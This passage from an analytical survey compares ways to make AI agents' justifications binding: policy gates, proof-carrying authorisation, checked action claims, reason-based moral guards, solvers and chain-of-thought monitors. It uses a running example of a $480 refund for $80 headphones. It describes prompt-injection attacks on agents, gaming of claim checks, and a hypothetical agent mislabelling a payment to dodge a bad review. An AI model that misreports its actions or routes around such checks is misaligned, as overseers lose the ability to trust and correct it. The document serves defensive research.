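A gate also needs a way to combine several tests into one verdict. Many systems for detecting fraud or abuse add up weighted signals and act when the total is high enough. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that such a score cannot replace a list of conditions that must all hold. Lavi calls the list a "Right-to-Act" boundary. If each condition Cᵢ is 1 when it holds for action a and 0 when it fails, the two approaches are:

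List: allow a only if Cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i

Score: allow a if w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … ≥ θ

Here each x is a signal between 0 and 1, each w is its weight, and θ is the threshold.

Suppose the shop scores refunds on four yes-or-no signals, each with a weight of 0.25, and allows any refund that scores at least 0.7. The signals are that the amount is under $500, the customer has logged in, the order is recent, and the amount is no more than the price paid. The $480 refund has the first three but not the fourth, so it scores 0.75 and goes through. A rule that required all four would block it, because the other signals couldn't make up for a refund six times the price paid.

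Lavi's proof generalises this case. Lavi takes an action that fails one required condition and sets the other signals high enough to reach the threshold, so the score allows an action that the list rejects. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold on their own, which isn't always true. If the shop raised its threshold to 0.8, only a refund with all four signals would pass, so the score and the list would allow the same refunds. Lavi allows for this by saying that no choice of weights works unless it turns the score into a set of hard constraints.

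The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definitions, but it identifies a practical danger. Suppose the shop keeps its threshold at 0.7, with a weight of 0.4 for the price signal and 0.2 for each of the others. Without the price signal, a refund can score at most 0.6, so the price condition is mandatory. Then somebody adds a fifth signal, "long-standing customer", with a weight of 0.2. A refund can now reach 0.8 without the price signal, so the price condition has become optional although nobody changed it. Adding a favourable signal to a list of required conditions can't make an existing condition optional.

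FORGE, Tether and the Open Agent Passport already behave like Lavi's list, since a single denial blocks an action however many other rules are satisfied. Lavi separates the boundary from authorisation because an authorised action may still lack sufficient evidence or context. In the paper's main example, a platform's model rates an account as abusive with high confidence, but nobody has ruled out a compromised device. The boundary would trigger a request for more information instead of a suspension. However, Lavi leaves each field to define the conditions, and "sufficient context" is much harder to turn into a yes-or-no test than a spending limit.

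### The refund at a policy gate

The sample refund policy in Uchibeke's paper has three main tests: the amount must be within the limit, the currency must be supported, and the reason code must be on an approved list. The shop's limit is $500, so a $480 refund in dollars with an approved code for damaged goods passes all three.

The reason code is a small exception to the rule that policy gates ignore explanations. An unlisted code would block the refund, so the code is technically a binding justification. But the agent picks the code, and the sample policy doesn't compare it with the order, so the agent can use any listed code whether or not it fits.

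The payment stops only if somebody has written the rule that compares a refund with the order. In the style of FORGE, it could be:

Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), PricePaid(order, price), amount > price

If the gate reads the price from the shop's own database, it gets $80 and blocks the refund. A shop would probably add the rule after seeing this mistake once.

But the agent also supplies the order number. If the same customer had bought a $600 television, the agent could attach the headphone refund to that order, and a $480 refund would pass. To catch this, the gate would need to check which item is being refunded, and a call with only an amount and an order number doesn't identify the item.

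## Justifications checked against independent facts

To catch the television refund, the shop could require the agent to name the item and then check the answer against the order. If the agent writes "headphones" but the order contains only a television, the gate blocks the payment. Supporters of this approach require the agent to justify an action before taking it, and they require the gate to check that justification against trusted facts.

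### Proof-carrying code

The idea is about thirty years old and comes from operating systems. Some programs run faster inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, but faulty or malicious code there can corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel should have a public safety policy and accept outside code only with a formal proof that the code obeys it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), sets out the method in more detail:

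1. The recipient publishes the policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The producer uses a standard procedure to turn the program into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the statement and sends it with the program.
4. The recipient derives the statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it. The program can then run any number of times without further checks.

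Because of the last step, a producer gains nothing by proving an easier statement about some other program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The recipient therefore doesn't need to trust the producer, only the policy and the simple program that checks proofs.

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. Necula's main example is a hand-written function that sums a list of numbers in a loop. To prove it safe, someone has to find a condition that holds on every pass, for example that one register still contains a valid list and another contains an integer. The producer supplies this condition, and the recipient only has to check that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it.

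### Proofs of permission

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the same idea to access requests. In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob's policy lets Alice read it, and Bob trusts a third party, Charlie, to certify which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Alice sends a request signed with her key, a certificate signed by Charlie, and a proof that amounts to this:

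1. Charlie certified that the key is Alice's, and Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so the key is Alice's.
2. The key signed "read foo", so the request comes from Alice.
3. Alice may read foo, so the server should grant the request.

The server checks the signatures and each step of the proof, but it doesn't have to find the proof. Appel and Felten chose a logic in which people can define their own rules for matters such as delegation and expiry. This makes the logic so flexible that no algorithm can settle every statement in it, but checking a finished proof is still simple.

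Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2001), in *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System*, built a working version for web pages. They renamed the approach "proof-carrying authorization" because it establishes what someone may do rather than who they are. A copied proof would work just as well for a thief, so their server puts a unique session identifier into the statement each client must prove.

Alice gives the server Charlie's certificate, which is new evidence, and the proof, which saves the server a search. The refund agent's note, "item arrived damaged", contains no new evidence and doesn't spare the server any searching.

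### Action claims and trusted facts

Zhu and Wang cite this work as a precedent for explanation-bound tool execution, but they require much less than a proof. The agent fills in a form, and the gate compares the entries with its own records.

1. The agent proposes a tool call and submits the form. The entries are action claims about the purpose of the action, the tool, the policy rules that apply, the expected effect, the risk, the agent's uncertainty and any untrusted text in its context. The form also includes digests, which are short fingerprints of the request, policy and call, so that the gate can detect outdated information.
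2. The gate loads its trusted facts. They include the current policy, the tools available for this request, and an *intent certificate*, which records what the user's request permits.
3. The gate compares the claims with the facts. Each comparison has one of the four outcomes in the table.
4. The gate takes the strictest resulting decision. High-risk tools go to review even if every claim matches.

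| Outcome | Meaning | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The claim agrees with the trusted fact | The form and the call name the same permitted tool | Allow |
| Soft | The claim is weak or incomplete, without contradicting a critical fact | The agent understates the risk | Review |
| Hard | The claim or the call contradicts a critical fact | The form names one order and the call another | Deny |
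| Unknown | The gate cannot obtain the fact it needs | The policy record is unavailable | Review |

If the agent reports high uncertainty, the action goes to review. A report of low uncertainty has no effect, because otherwise the agent could gain permission by sounding confident.

The claim check then joins the system's other controls. With the three decisions ordered allow < review < deny, the final decision is:

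d* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

Here d₀ comes from ordinary authorisation, d_E from the claim check, and d_X from controls on the action's effects. The action can execute only if all three decisions are "allow".

A review produces a draft that cannot execute. If someone later approves the draft, the gate must reload the facts and recompute the decision. As written, however, the formula never lets a high-risk action run, because it returns "review" again after the approval. A working system would have to treat the approval as a new trusted fact, and Zhu and Wang did not test that step.

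### The refund as a set of claims

For amounts, the scheme uses a simple rule:

payload ≤ claim ≤ authorised bound

The payload is the amount in the tool call. If the agent proposes a $480 refund and claims that $480 is owed, the gate tests 480 ≤ 480 ≤ 80 and denies the refund because the second comparison fails. If the agent claims $80 but leaves $480 in the call, the first comparison fails. An $80 refund with a claim of $80 passes.

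The result depends on the source of the $80 bound, which in Zhu and Wang's design is the intent certificate. If the software that writes the certificate copied the amount from a customer's demand for $480, the gate would test 480 ≤ 480 ≤ 480 and find no contradiction. The shop therefore has to take the bound from the order record.

Damage is harder to check than price. The published form has no field for the condition of goods, so "arrived damaged" would go into its free-text summary and remain advisory. If the shop added a field for it, a courier's damage report would make the claim a match, and an inspection that found the headphones intact would make it a hard contradiction. If no record showed whether they were damaged, the outcome would be unknown and the refund would go to review, where a member of staff might request a photograph.

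### The two main propositions

Zhu and Wang's first main proposition is that the claim check can never make the system more permissive (d* ≥ d₀ and d* ≥ d_X). This follows from taking the maximum, and it holds however persuasive or dishonest the explanation is. It assumes only that the system combines the decisions this way and has no override that reads the explanation.

The second proposition is that a hard result stops the action. This requires complete mediation, sound comparisons, and correct, current facts. The gate must also make a fresh decision at the moment of action. Otherwise, it could approve a refund in the morning and pay it in the afternoon, after another agent had refunded the same order.

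The second proposition covers only contradictions that the gate detects. If the order record wrongly lists the headphones at $800, a $480 refund does not contradict it. Zhu and Wang also exclude mistakes in classifying the user's intent, a large exclusion because the certificate sets the limits for much of the rest of the check.

### A test with a built-in answer key

Zhu and Wang tested how much each part of the check contributes by running 136 cases through the full check and three weaker versions. They wrote the cases from eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense, exporting records and deleting a record. Ninety-six cases contained a hard contradiction, 32 had softer problems, and 8 had no fault.

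| What the gate required | Hard contradictions allowed | Softer problems allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any free-text reason | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A form in the correct format | 57.3% | 15.6% |
| A form that also agrees with the tool call | 36.5% | 15.6% |
| The full check against trusted facts | 0% | 0% |

The free-text requirement stopped nothing by itself, since the only cases held back involved high-risk tools, which went to review whatever the reason given. Requiring the correct format barely reduced the share of hard contradictions allowed, because a false claim can be well formed. Comparing the form with the tool call caught more, but it can't catch an agent that proposes the wrong action and describes it accurately. Catching that error requires a separate record of what the user wanted.

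The 0% shows that the software follows its specification. Zhu and Wang took the expected answers from the same rules that the full check implements, so a mistake in the rules would appear in both the gate and the answer key, and the test couldn't reveal it. The test cases also don't include attackers who adapt to the gate or explanations from everyday use.

In a second test, the researchers connected the check to a system that drafts actions. The full check let none of 48 hard cases become a draft, while the free-text version let all 48 through. This shows that the check can run in a working request path, but no request went further than a draft, so the test did not cover execution. Zhu and Wang have not released their code, and they disclose a potential competing interest because their organisation, Accentrust, maintains OpenPort, the system the check is designed to work with.

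### Can models fill in the form?

A claim check also needs an agent that can state its claims correctly. Zhu and Wang gave four hosted models 12 invented tasks, twice each, with the relevant facts and exact digests in the prompt. The gate reached the specified decision from the model's form in 71 of 96 first attempts.

GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B each succeeded in all 24 attempts, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B succeeded in 7. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 16, and its other 8 attempts failed because the hosting service returned no response. When the models received feedback and tried again, total successes fell from 71 to 66 because eight right attempts became wrong and only three wrong ones became right. In a separate set of 32 attempts to repair forms with deliberate errors, 19 succeeded. The researchers later ran the saved claims through a newer version of the gate, and the three totals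 fell to 70, 65 and 17.

The gate did not return "allow" in any of the 64 attempts involving an action it should deny. The main risk of using a weak model is extra work for staff, because a form that the gate cannot read goes to review even if the action is harmless. Only 2 of Nemotron's 24 first attempts had the correct format. None of the four models was among the strongest of the time, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but a gate that reads only the tool call avoids this source of error altogether.

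### Justification Proofs

In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), the agent only states what it wants to do, such as shut down a particular cloud server, and other software writes the justification. This *Justification Proof* is a structured record, not a mathematical proof. It contains the action, the relevant facts at that moment, the policies that apply, the risk, and the widest authority the system may grant.

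Several separate evaluator programs examine the record. One might check the written policy, another might check which systems depend on the server, and a third might estimate the likely effect of shutting it down. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three types of evaluator, and some evaluators can veto actions on protected resources. If the record passes, the system uses it to derive a temporary credential that covers only the approved action. For the server, the credential permits one shutdown within five minutes, after a final check that the server no longer carries traffic.

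This justification is binding because the content of the record limits what can execute. But the record contains the grounds on which the infrastructure permits the action, and it is not reliable evidence of why the agent tried to shut the server down.

He and Yu claim that no high-stakes action can execute without a recorded justification and approval. They assume that the platform enforces the credential's limits, that nobody can secretly alter the records, that the approval rule works as configured, and that the stored record matches the real action. If the record contains outdated facts, the system may work as designed and still approve the wrong action.

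The only experiment used 10,000 requests in a simulated cloud, 2,400 of them unsafe. The full system blocked or escalated all the unsafe requests. A simpler policy check, which left agents with their usual broad access, stopped 86%. The other 336 got through because the check used outdated facts or lacked information about which systems depended on the target. A policy check with better facts might have stopped them too.

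The evidence for temporary credentials is clearer. Without them, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approved action would have succeeded, because the agent would have kept its broad access. Relying on a single evaluator would have let through 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output. He and Yu call the experiment a mechanism validation and warn against reading it as evidence about uncontrolled conditions. They don't report how many of the 7,600 legitimate requests the system blocked, so its rate of false blocks is unknown.

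### What a claim adds to a direct check

A policy gate with the price rule blocks the $480 refund without any claim from the agent. This is the hardest objection to answer about checked justifications, and one of Zhu and Wang's own results supports it.

The test used 23 proposed banking actions adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Twelve were attacks that served an attacker's goal instead of the user's task. The existing controls already kept all 12 from executing immediately, because the banking tools were high-risk and every use of them went to review. The claim check denied the 12 outright instead. That has some value, since a tired reviewer might approve a transfer waiting in a queue. But the explanations in this test described the attackers' actions truthfully. The contradiction was between the proposed action and the intent certificate, and a gate could have found it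 by comparing those two directly.

The objection also follows from the first proposition. If claims can only make decisions stricter, adding a claim check to a gate can help only by blocking actions the gate would otherwise allow. For example, an agent might propose an $80 refund on the correct order while its form describes a $60 refund for a phone case. The payment breaks no limit, but the mismatch suggests that the agent is confused or that something altered the call after the agent wrote the form. An attacker who controls both the call and the form can avoid a mismatch by making them agree.

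A claim can also provide a detail that the tool call lacks, such as the item in the television case. But the shop could get the same detail by making "item" a required field in the refund tool. A claim used this way is hardly different from an ordinary parameter, and the protection comes from comparing the item with the order.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate that takes its facts from the live database and a log of earlier events rather than from the agent's claims. In one example, text injected into a tool's output leads a shop's agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The injected text includes a claim that the customer has already approved, but the gate blocks the call because it accepts only a confirmation that the customer gives on a trusted screen for that exact exchange.

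The gate was tested on simulated customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. Overall task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its denials, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate test of prompt injection, the gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the agents in that test had permission only to read data and many of the tasks required changing it.

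Agents can still bring a gate something it could not easily obtain itself, in the same two ways that Alice helped Bob's server.

One kind of independent fact is signed evidence. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), one server's decision can depend on a value from another server. For example, an agent asking Chase to make a transfer can attach an account balance signed by Citi. Chase's server checks the signature instead of trusting the agent's figure, and confirms that the transfer follows from the user's task. The shop's agent could likewise attach a damage report signed by the courier. If the gate has no access to the courier's records, the report could lead it to approve a refund it would otherwise send for review. The agent only delivers the report, and the courier's signature justifies the refund.

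The other is a proof that is hard to find. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a formal proof to every tool call. The gate, called the Airlock, works out what the agent must prove from an agreed contract, a model of what each tool can do, and the information available to the agent. In the main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the booking complies with the contract, so the booking doesn't run.

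Ciliberto and colleagues argue that an ordinary policy gate can enforce only rules it can decide immediately, whereas a proof can show that an action satisfies any precisely stated condition. For instance, a car must not crash, but it is hard to write rules in advance for every situation in which braking or steering might cause a crash. If the gate requires a proof, the agent has to justify only the action it proposes to take now.

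This is the best case for making the agent supply a justification, but the travel contract doesn't need one. A policy gate could easily check that a €900 booking fits a €2,000 budget and that a hotel's rating is at least 7. The same applies to an example in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), where an agent may delete a user's 52-day-old draft but not a file in a shared folder outside its permitted scope. The benefit should appear with harder requirements, but these also block more safe actions, because an agent that cannot find a proof cannot act.

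A proof also can't supply a missing fact. For judgments such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties to a proof-carrying contract appoint an "expert" in advance. This may be a particular language model with a fixed prompt. The expert's verdict counts as true, and the agent can't get a better rating by asking again. The shop could likewise appoint a model to assess customers' photographs of damaged goods. The gate could then guarantee that every damage refund had a favourable verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

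## Permitted actions derived from explicit reasons

Under a proof-carrying contract, an agent picks an action and then looks for a proof that the action complies. Some researchers in machine ethics, which studies how to make AI systems behave ethically, would reverse the order. Their systems start from facts that count for or against acting, compute which actions those facts permit, and only then let the agent choose. The computation that sets the limit is also the explanation for it, so the explanation can't differ from how the limit was actually set. Supporters see this as the fullest way to make reasons binding.

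### Reasons, default rules and priorities

Jahn and colleagues object that most agents squeeze the pursuit of a task and the limits on it into the single policy π, where nobody can inspect or dispute the limits separately. Their design, GRACE, splits the policy into three modules:

Φ = moral module(o)

a′ = decision module(Φ, o)

a = guard(a′, Φ, o)

Here o is the latest observation. The moral module works out Φ, the set of permitted *action types*, such as "protect the patient's privacy". The decision module contains the original agent, which may be a language model, and proposes a concrete action a′ that serves its task. The guard lets a′ through only if it fits a permitted type. Anything the language model writes about its own motives remains advisory.

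The moral module stores a *reason theory*, an idea adapted from the philosopher John Horty. The theory consists of the kinds of fact that can count as reasons, *default rules* that link a fact to an action type unless something outweighs it, and priorities between the rules.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the logic for an earlier version of the design. Their example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If it walks into somebody on the bridge, that person falls into the water. The robot has two rules and a priority:

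δ₁: a person is on the bridge → wait

δ₂: a person is drowning → rescue them

δ₁ < δ₂

Suppose one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge, blocking the way. The robot can't both wait and attempt a rescue, so it looks for a *proper scenario*. This is a set containing exactly those rules that meet three conditions: their facts hold, their conclusions don't clash with the rest of the set, and no applicable rule of higher priority contradicts them. The set {δ₁} fails because δ₂ outranks δ₁, while {δ₂} passes. The permitted next steps are then:

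S = ⋂ T(δ), over every rule δ in the proper scenario

T(δ) is the set of steps that could begin the action that δ calls for. Here S contains only the step towards the drowning person, so S works as a shield that the robot has computed from reasons.

Without the priority, {δ₁} and {δ₂} would both be proper scenarios, and the robot would pick one at random. If it picked {δ₁}, the shield would remove the step towards the drowning person and leave the others.

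### The therapy assistant

GRACE's main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant built on a language model, which Jahn and colleagues use as an illustration and explicitly don't endorse. It starts with these rules:

δ₁: X is private information → protect X

δ₂: the patient wishes for X → follow the wish

δ₁ < δ₂

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private. The message contains no explicit wish, so only δ₁ applies, and the only permitted action type is protecting the location. An effective emergency call would disclose the location, so the decision module proposes doing nothing. The guard approves this because it keeps the location private.

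Every step of this derivation is valid and the explanation is entirely faithful, but the result is appalling because the theory had no rule about harm.

A moral advisor, who may be a person, a committee or another system, can now correct it. The advisor's feedback names the action taken, the type of action expected instead, and the reason: the assistant did nothing, but it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. A bare verdict of "wrong" would leave the system to guess which feature of the case mattered. With the reason, the module can add a rule:

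δ₃: harm X is foreseeable → report the risk of X

The module ranks δ₃ above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here δ₁. Before changing anything, it checks which component was at fault. If reporting had already been the required action type, the decision module and the guard would have been at fault, and the reason theory would not have needed to change.

Later a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting outranks privacy, but there is no ranking between reporting the risk and following the patient's wish, and the assistant can't do both. Φ therefore contains both as alternatives. If the decision module chooses to report and proposes dialling a number, the guard checks whether dialling it counts as reporting the risk, and can block the call if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service.

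So the reasons blocked a misdirected call but left open whether to call for help at all. The neural decision module decided that, on grounds the derivation doesn't record. Jahn and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength because the module can estimate how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would work. That is reasonable, but if the assistant had stayed silent, a family asking why would learn only that silence was permitted, a limitation that action masks share.

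An advisor could close the gap by ranking δ₃ above δ₂. But priorities apply to whole rules, regardless of how much is at stake, so any foreseeable harm would outrank any wish, including a patient's wish to keep quiet about running on a sore knee. To avoid this, the advisor would have to separate serious harm from minor harm, and the module would have to tell them apart.

Because reporting outranks privacy in this example, protecting the location drops out of Φ. If the assistant follows the patient's wish and makes no report, nothing in Φ requires it to keep the location private, even though the report was the only good ground for disclosing it. A designer could add a rule to fix this, but the problem is easy to miss because each rule looks sensible by itself.

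Advisors can also disagree. If one advisor criticised the bridge robot for waiting and another later criticised it for attempting the rescue, Baum and colleagues' update procedure would rank each rule above the other. The paper leaves inconsistent feedback to future research.

### Finding a justification for a chosen action

An older system shows how closely an explanation can match a decision. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot scores each possible action on seven duties, and each score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The table gives the scores for four of the robot's six actions on four of the duties after a patient has refused medication.

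| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Maximise the patient's good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot ranks the actions using a ten-clause principle that a learning program derived from ethicists' judgments on pairs of actions. Under one clause, an action ranks higher if it scores at least one point better on harm and isn't too much worse on certain other duties. This puts warning above charging. Warning and notifying differ only in their effect on autonomy, which warning damages less, so the robot warns the patient that it will notify an overseer if the refusal continues.

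The original robot sorted its actions this way but couldn't explain the result. Liao and colleagues turn the scores into arguments for actions, and the clauses into attacks on the arguments for weaker actions. An action is *justified* if its argument can be defended against every attack. They prove that an action is justified exactly when the robot's sorting procedure could put it first, so the explanation can't justify an action that the robot would have ranked lower. The reasons still depend on learned numbers. A relative who asks why one point of harm outweighs one point of autonomy would need to see the ethicists' original cases. The paper reports no experiment and leaves linking the clauses to those cases for later work.

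In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) describe a governor that searches formally written legal and ethical rules for a justification after an opaque system has proposed an action. They compare this to how people often act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that a society can overlook the original motive if the action and the reasons offered for it meet its moral or legal standards. They would even let a second neural network produce the reasons, provided the reasons consistently met those standards. Their paper is a research manifesto, and they haven't tested a system.

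How far such a search limits the system depends on what counts as finding a justification. Suppose the bridge robot proposes to stand still while somebody drowns. A governor looking for any supporting reason would find one, since there is a person on the bridge. It would approve a rescue just as readily. The two standards are:

Search: allow a if some applicable reason supports a

Derivation: allow a only if a is still permitted after weighing all the applicable reasons

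Adding a reason to the theory can only loosen the first standard, because it gives the governor another way to justify approving an action. Under the second, a new reason can also remove options. If the shop added the rule "an upset customer is a reason to pay extra", a search could use it to justify the $480 refund for the $80 headphones, but a derivation would also require weighing the shop's reasons for refunding no more than the price paid.

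Benzmüller and Lomfeld leave open how strong a justification must be. A strict governor could require one that survives every counterargument, and it would then allow the same actions as a system that derives its permitted actions from the same rules. The reasons would be equally binding in both cases, although the governor's justification still wouldn't show why the system had proposed the action.

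### Answers computed by a solver

A language model can also hand its final step to a program. The model translates a question into formal code, and a *solver*, which is conventional software that follows fixed rules, computes the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) is an early example of this approach. For the shop's refund, the model might write:

damaged = true

price = 80

refund = price if damaged, otherwise 0

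The solver returns $80. With an ordinary chain of thought, the reasoning could soundly support $80 and the model's final answer could still be $480. If the shop pays only what the solver returns, this mismatch can't happen, because the result has to follow from the written reasons.

The guarantee doesn't cover the translation. If the model copied the customer's demand and wrote "price = 480", the solver would return $480 without making any mistake. The model could also choose a figure first and write "refund = 480", and the code would then contain no reasoning. As with typed action claims, the shop would have to take the price from its order record, but here it would also have to set the formula itself.

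GRACE has to translate the patient's message into facts before it can derive which actions are permitted. A patient might write only that everyone will be better off next week. If the system doesn't recognise this as a sign of foreseeable harm, δ₃ never applies, and the derivation is correct but based on an incomplete description. Learned action masks have the same problem when a network misreads a digit. The need for this translation also limits what an advisor can teach, since a new reason is useful only if the system can detect when it holds.

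Second, the guard has to decide whether a concrete action belongs to a permitted type. This is fairly easy when checking a telephone number but much harder when judging whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's wishes, and Jahn and colleagues accept that some of these checks will be probabilistic at best. Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that somebody has already listed the steps that could begin each type of action in every situation.

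Liao and colleagues address part of the first problem by letting the robot weigh arguments about its own perceptions. In their example, the battery registers as both low and fully charged. One rule treats a low reading as evidence against a full charge. The opposite rule applies only if the battery is working normally, and the robot has information that it isn't, so it concludes that the battery is low. This method can resolve a contradiction between readings, but it can't detect a false reading that nothing contradicts.

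### What the prototypes have tested

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a prototype of the reinforcement learning version in the bridge world. One neural network learns to deliver the package and another learns to rescue people. A third predicts which move is most likely to push somebody off the bridge, so that a filter can block it. A simulated judge criticises the robot's behaviour and supplies reasons.

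Dargasz reports that the robot learned to reason soundly from this feedback and that it acted in line with the duties it inferred. The judge taught it both rules and that rescue takes priority over waiting. This is evidence that the learning procedure works and that a robot can act on its conclusions, at least in a small grid world with two moral rules.

The prototype largely bypasses the translation of situations into facts, because the simulator supplies the morally relevant facts to the robot. The judge also works from hand-written rules, so the robot was never tested with a vague or inconsistent advisor. Even in this simplified setting, translating duties into steps proved awkward. The judge's rules define "rescue" as following the shortest path to the person in the water, so it may object to a robot that is already carrying out a rescue in a different way. The robot disregards such objections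 if it has already recognised the duty.

The filter is also weaker than a computed shield because it relies on a learned prediction and assumes that at most one move in any situation is dangerous. That assumption would fail if the robot stood on the bridge between two people. Dargasz calls the mechanism highly prototypical and notes that the test worlds excluded such situations.

Jahn and colleagues give no measurements for the language-model implementation, and the therapy assistant exists only as a worked example. They are developing a full open-source version of GRACE, which they plan to use to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent or worsens its performance, how reliably the agent follows the specified norms, and how well the system incorporates advice from real human overseers.

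## Stated reasons as advice to people and monitors

GRACE, policy gates and claim checks all need rules written in advance. Supporters of advisory reasons argue that for many decisions nobody can write such rules. They also argue that a reason can be useful without blocking anything, because a person or a program can read it and respond.

### Why leave reasons advisory?

Many standards that people apply to each other are hard to write as exact rules. Suppose the shop lets its agent give credit for late deliveries, provided the credit is proportionate to the trouble caused. A $40 credit on the $80 headphones may be reasonable if they were a birthday present that arrived after the birthday, but excessive if the customer never noticed the delay. The order record shows the delivery date but not how much trouble the delay caused. The shop could cap credit at 20% of the price, and a gate could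 enforce that cap perfectly, but both customers would then be limited to $16. A member of staff who reads the agent's reason can judge whether the credit is proportionate and ask for more detail.

Good faith is even harder to check, because it depends on why somebody acts. The agent might give a customer $10 to apologise for a delay, or to persuade them to delete a critical review. A gate that checks only the payment can't distinguish the two cases, but an honest account of the agent's reasons would show which one it was.

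Reasons also matter to the people a decision affects. If the shop tells a customer that it refused a refund because the return period ended on 3 May, the customer can produce a receipt showing that the parcel arrived a week later than the shop thought. A refusal without a reason gives them nothing to dispute. Some laws give people a right to reasons so that they can challenge decisions. The stated reason has to be the real one, because refuting an invented reason doesn't address the actual grounds for the refusal.

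Finally, requiring reasons in a checkable form may teach a system to write whatever passes. If the shop trains its agent on which refunds the gate allowed, the agent may learn to claim damage whenever the courier's records are too thin to contradict it, rather than only when goods are damaged. The training causes this problem, not the gate, and the same thing can happen to free text if developers reward an agent for reasoning that a reader likes. This argument therefore favours advisory reasons only if developers don't train on the reader's verdicts.

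None of these arguments justifies dropping a rule that works. The shop can block refunds above the price paid and still have somebody read the agent's reasons for other refunds.

### A second model as the reader

An agent's chain of thought is a better place to look for a hidden intention than its refund note, because the agent writes the note for the record but writes the chain of thought while working out what to do. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, a second program, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags signs that the agent is cheating, deceiving someone or exceeding its task. The monitor may also see the user's request and the agent's actions.

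Suppose the shop's agent reasons that the customer will post a bad review unless the shop pays $480, that $480 is under the limit, and that it should record the payment as compensation for damage. The payment would look ordinary to a monitor that saw only the refund and the note, but a monitor that read the reasoning would have good cause to flag it, even without knowing that the headphones cost $80.

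Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break this kind of monitoring into five conditions:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex work.
2. The text is in readable human language.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when it reads about it.
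5. Reading the text improves on reading the actions alone.

If an early condition fails, the later ones don't matter much. For instance, a better monitor helps little if the model can do its work without writing anything down.

Two of the conditions are fairly easy to measure in ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) uses a language model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models of the time did well on both. The paper presents these scores as a complement to tests in which models try to evade a monitor.

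The trend since then is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised concerns about their own newest models, although Google DeepMind still describes its model's reasoning as legible and informative.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

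A monitor could read only the actions and ignore the reasoning, which would avoid the question of whether the reasoning is faithful. The case for reading the reasoning therefore depends on the fifth condition, which Davies and Bearman call *uplift*. OpenAI was the first developer to report uplift in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish comparisons too, but the three companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

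*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results for two small models. A looped model runs the same layers several times before writing each piece of text, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Monitors given only the actions scored much lower overall than monitors given only the reasoning.

How much the reasoning could improve the score varied greatly between tasks. For the larger model at four loops, the action-only score was 95.6% on a legal-judgment task, so the reasoning could add at most 4.4 points. On tasks labelled "health" and "safety", the action-only score was about 4%. More loops also sometimes made the actions less revealing. When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, its action-only score on the legal task fell from 93.5% to 31.8%. These are small research models, and the gain may be quite different for a commercial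 agent.

There is also a mathematical limit on what reasoning text can contribute. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

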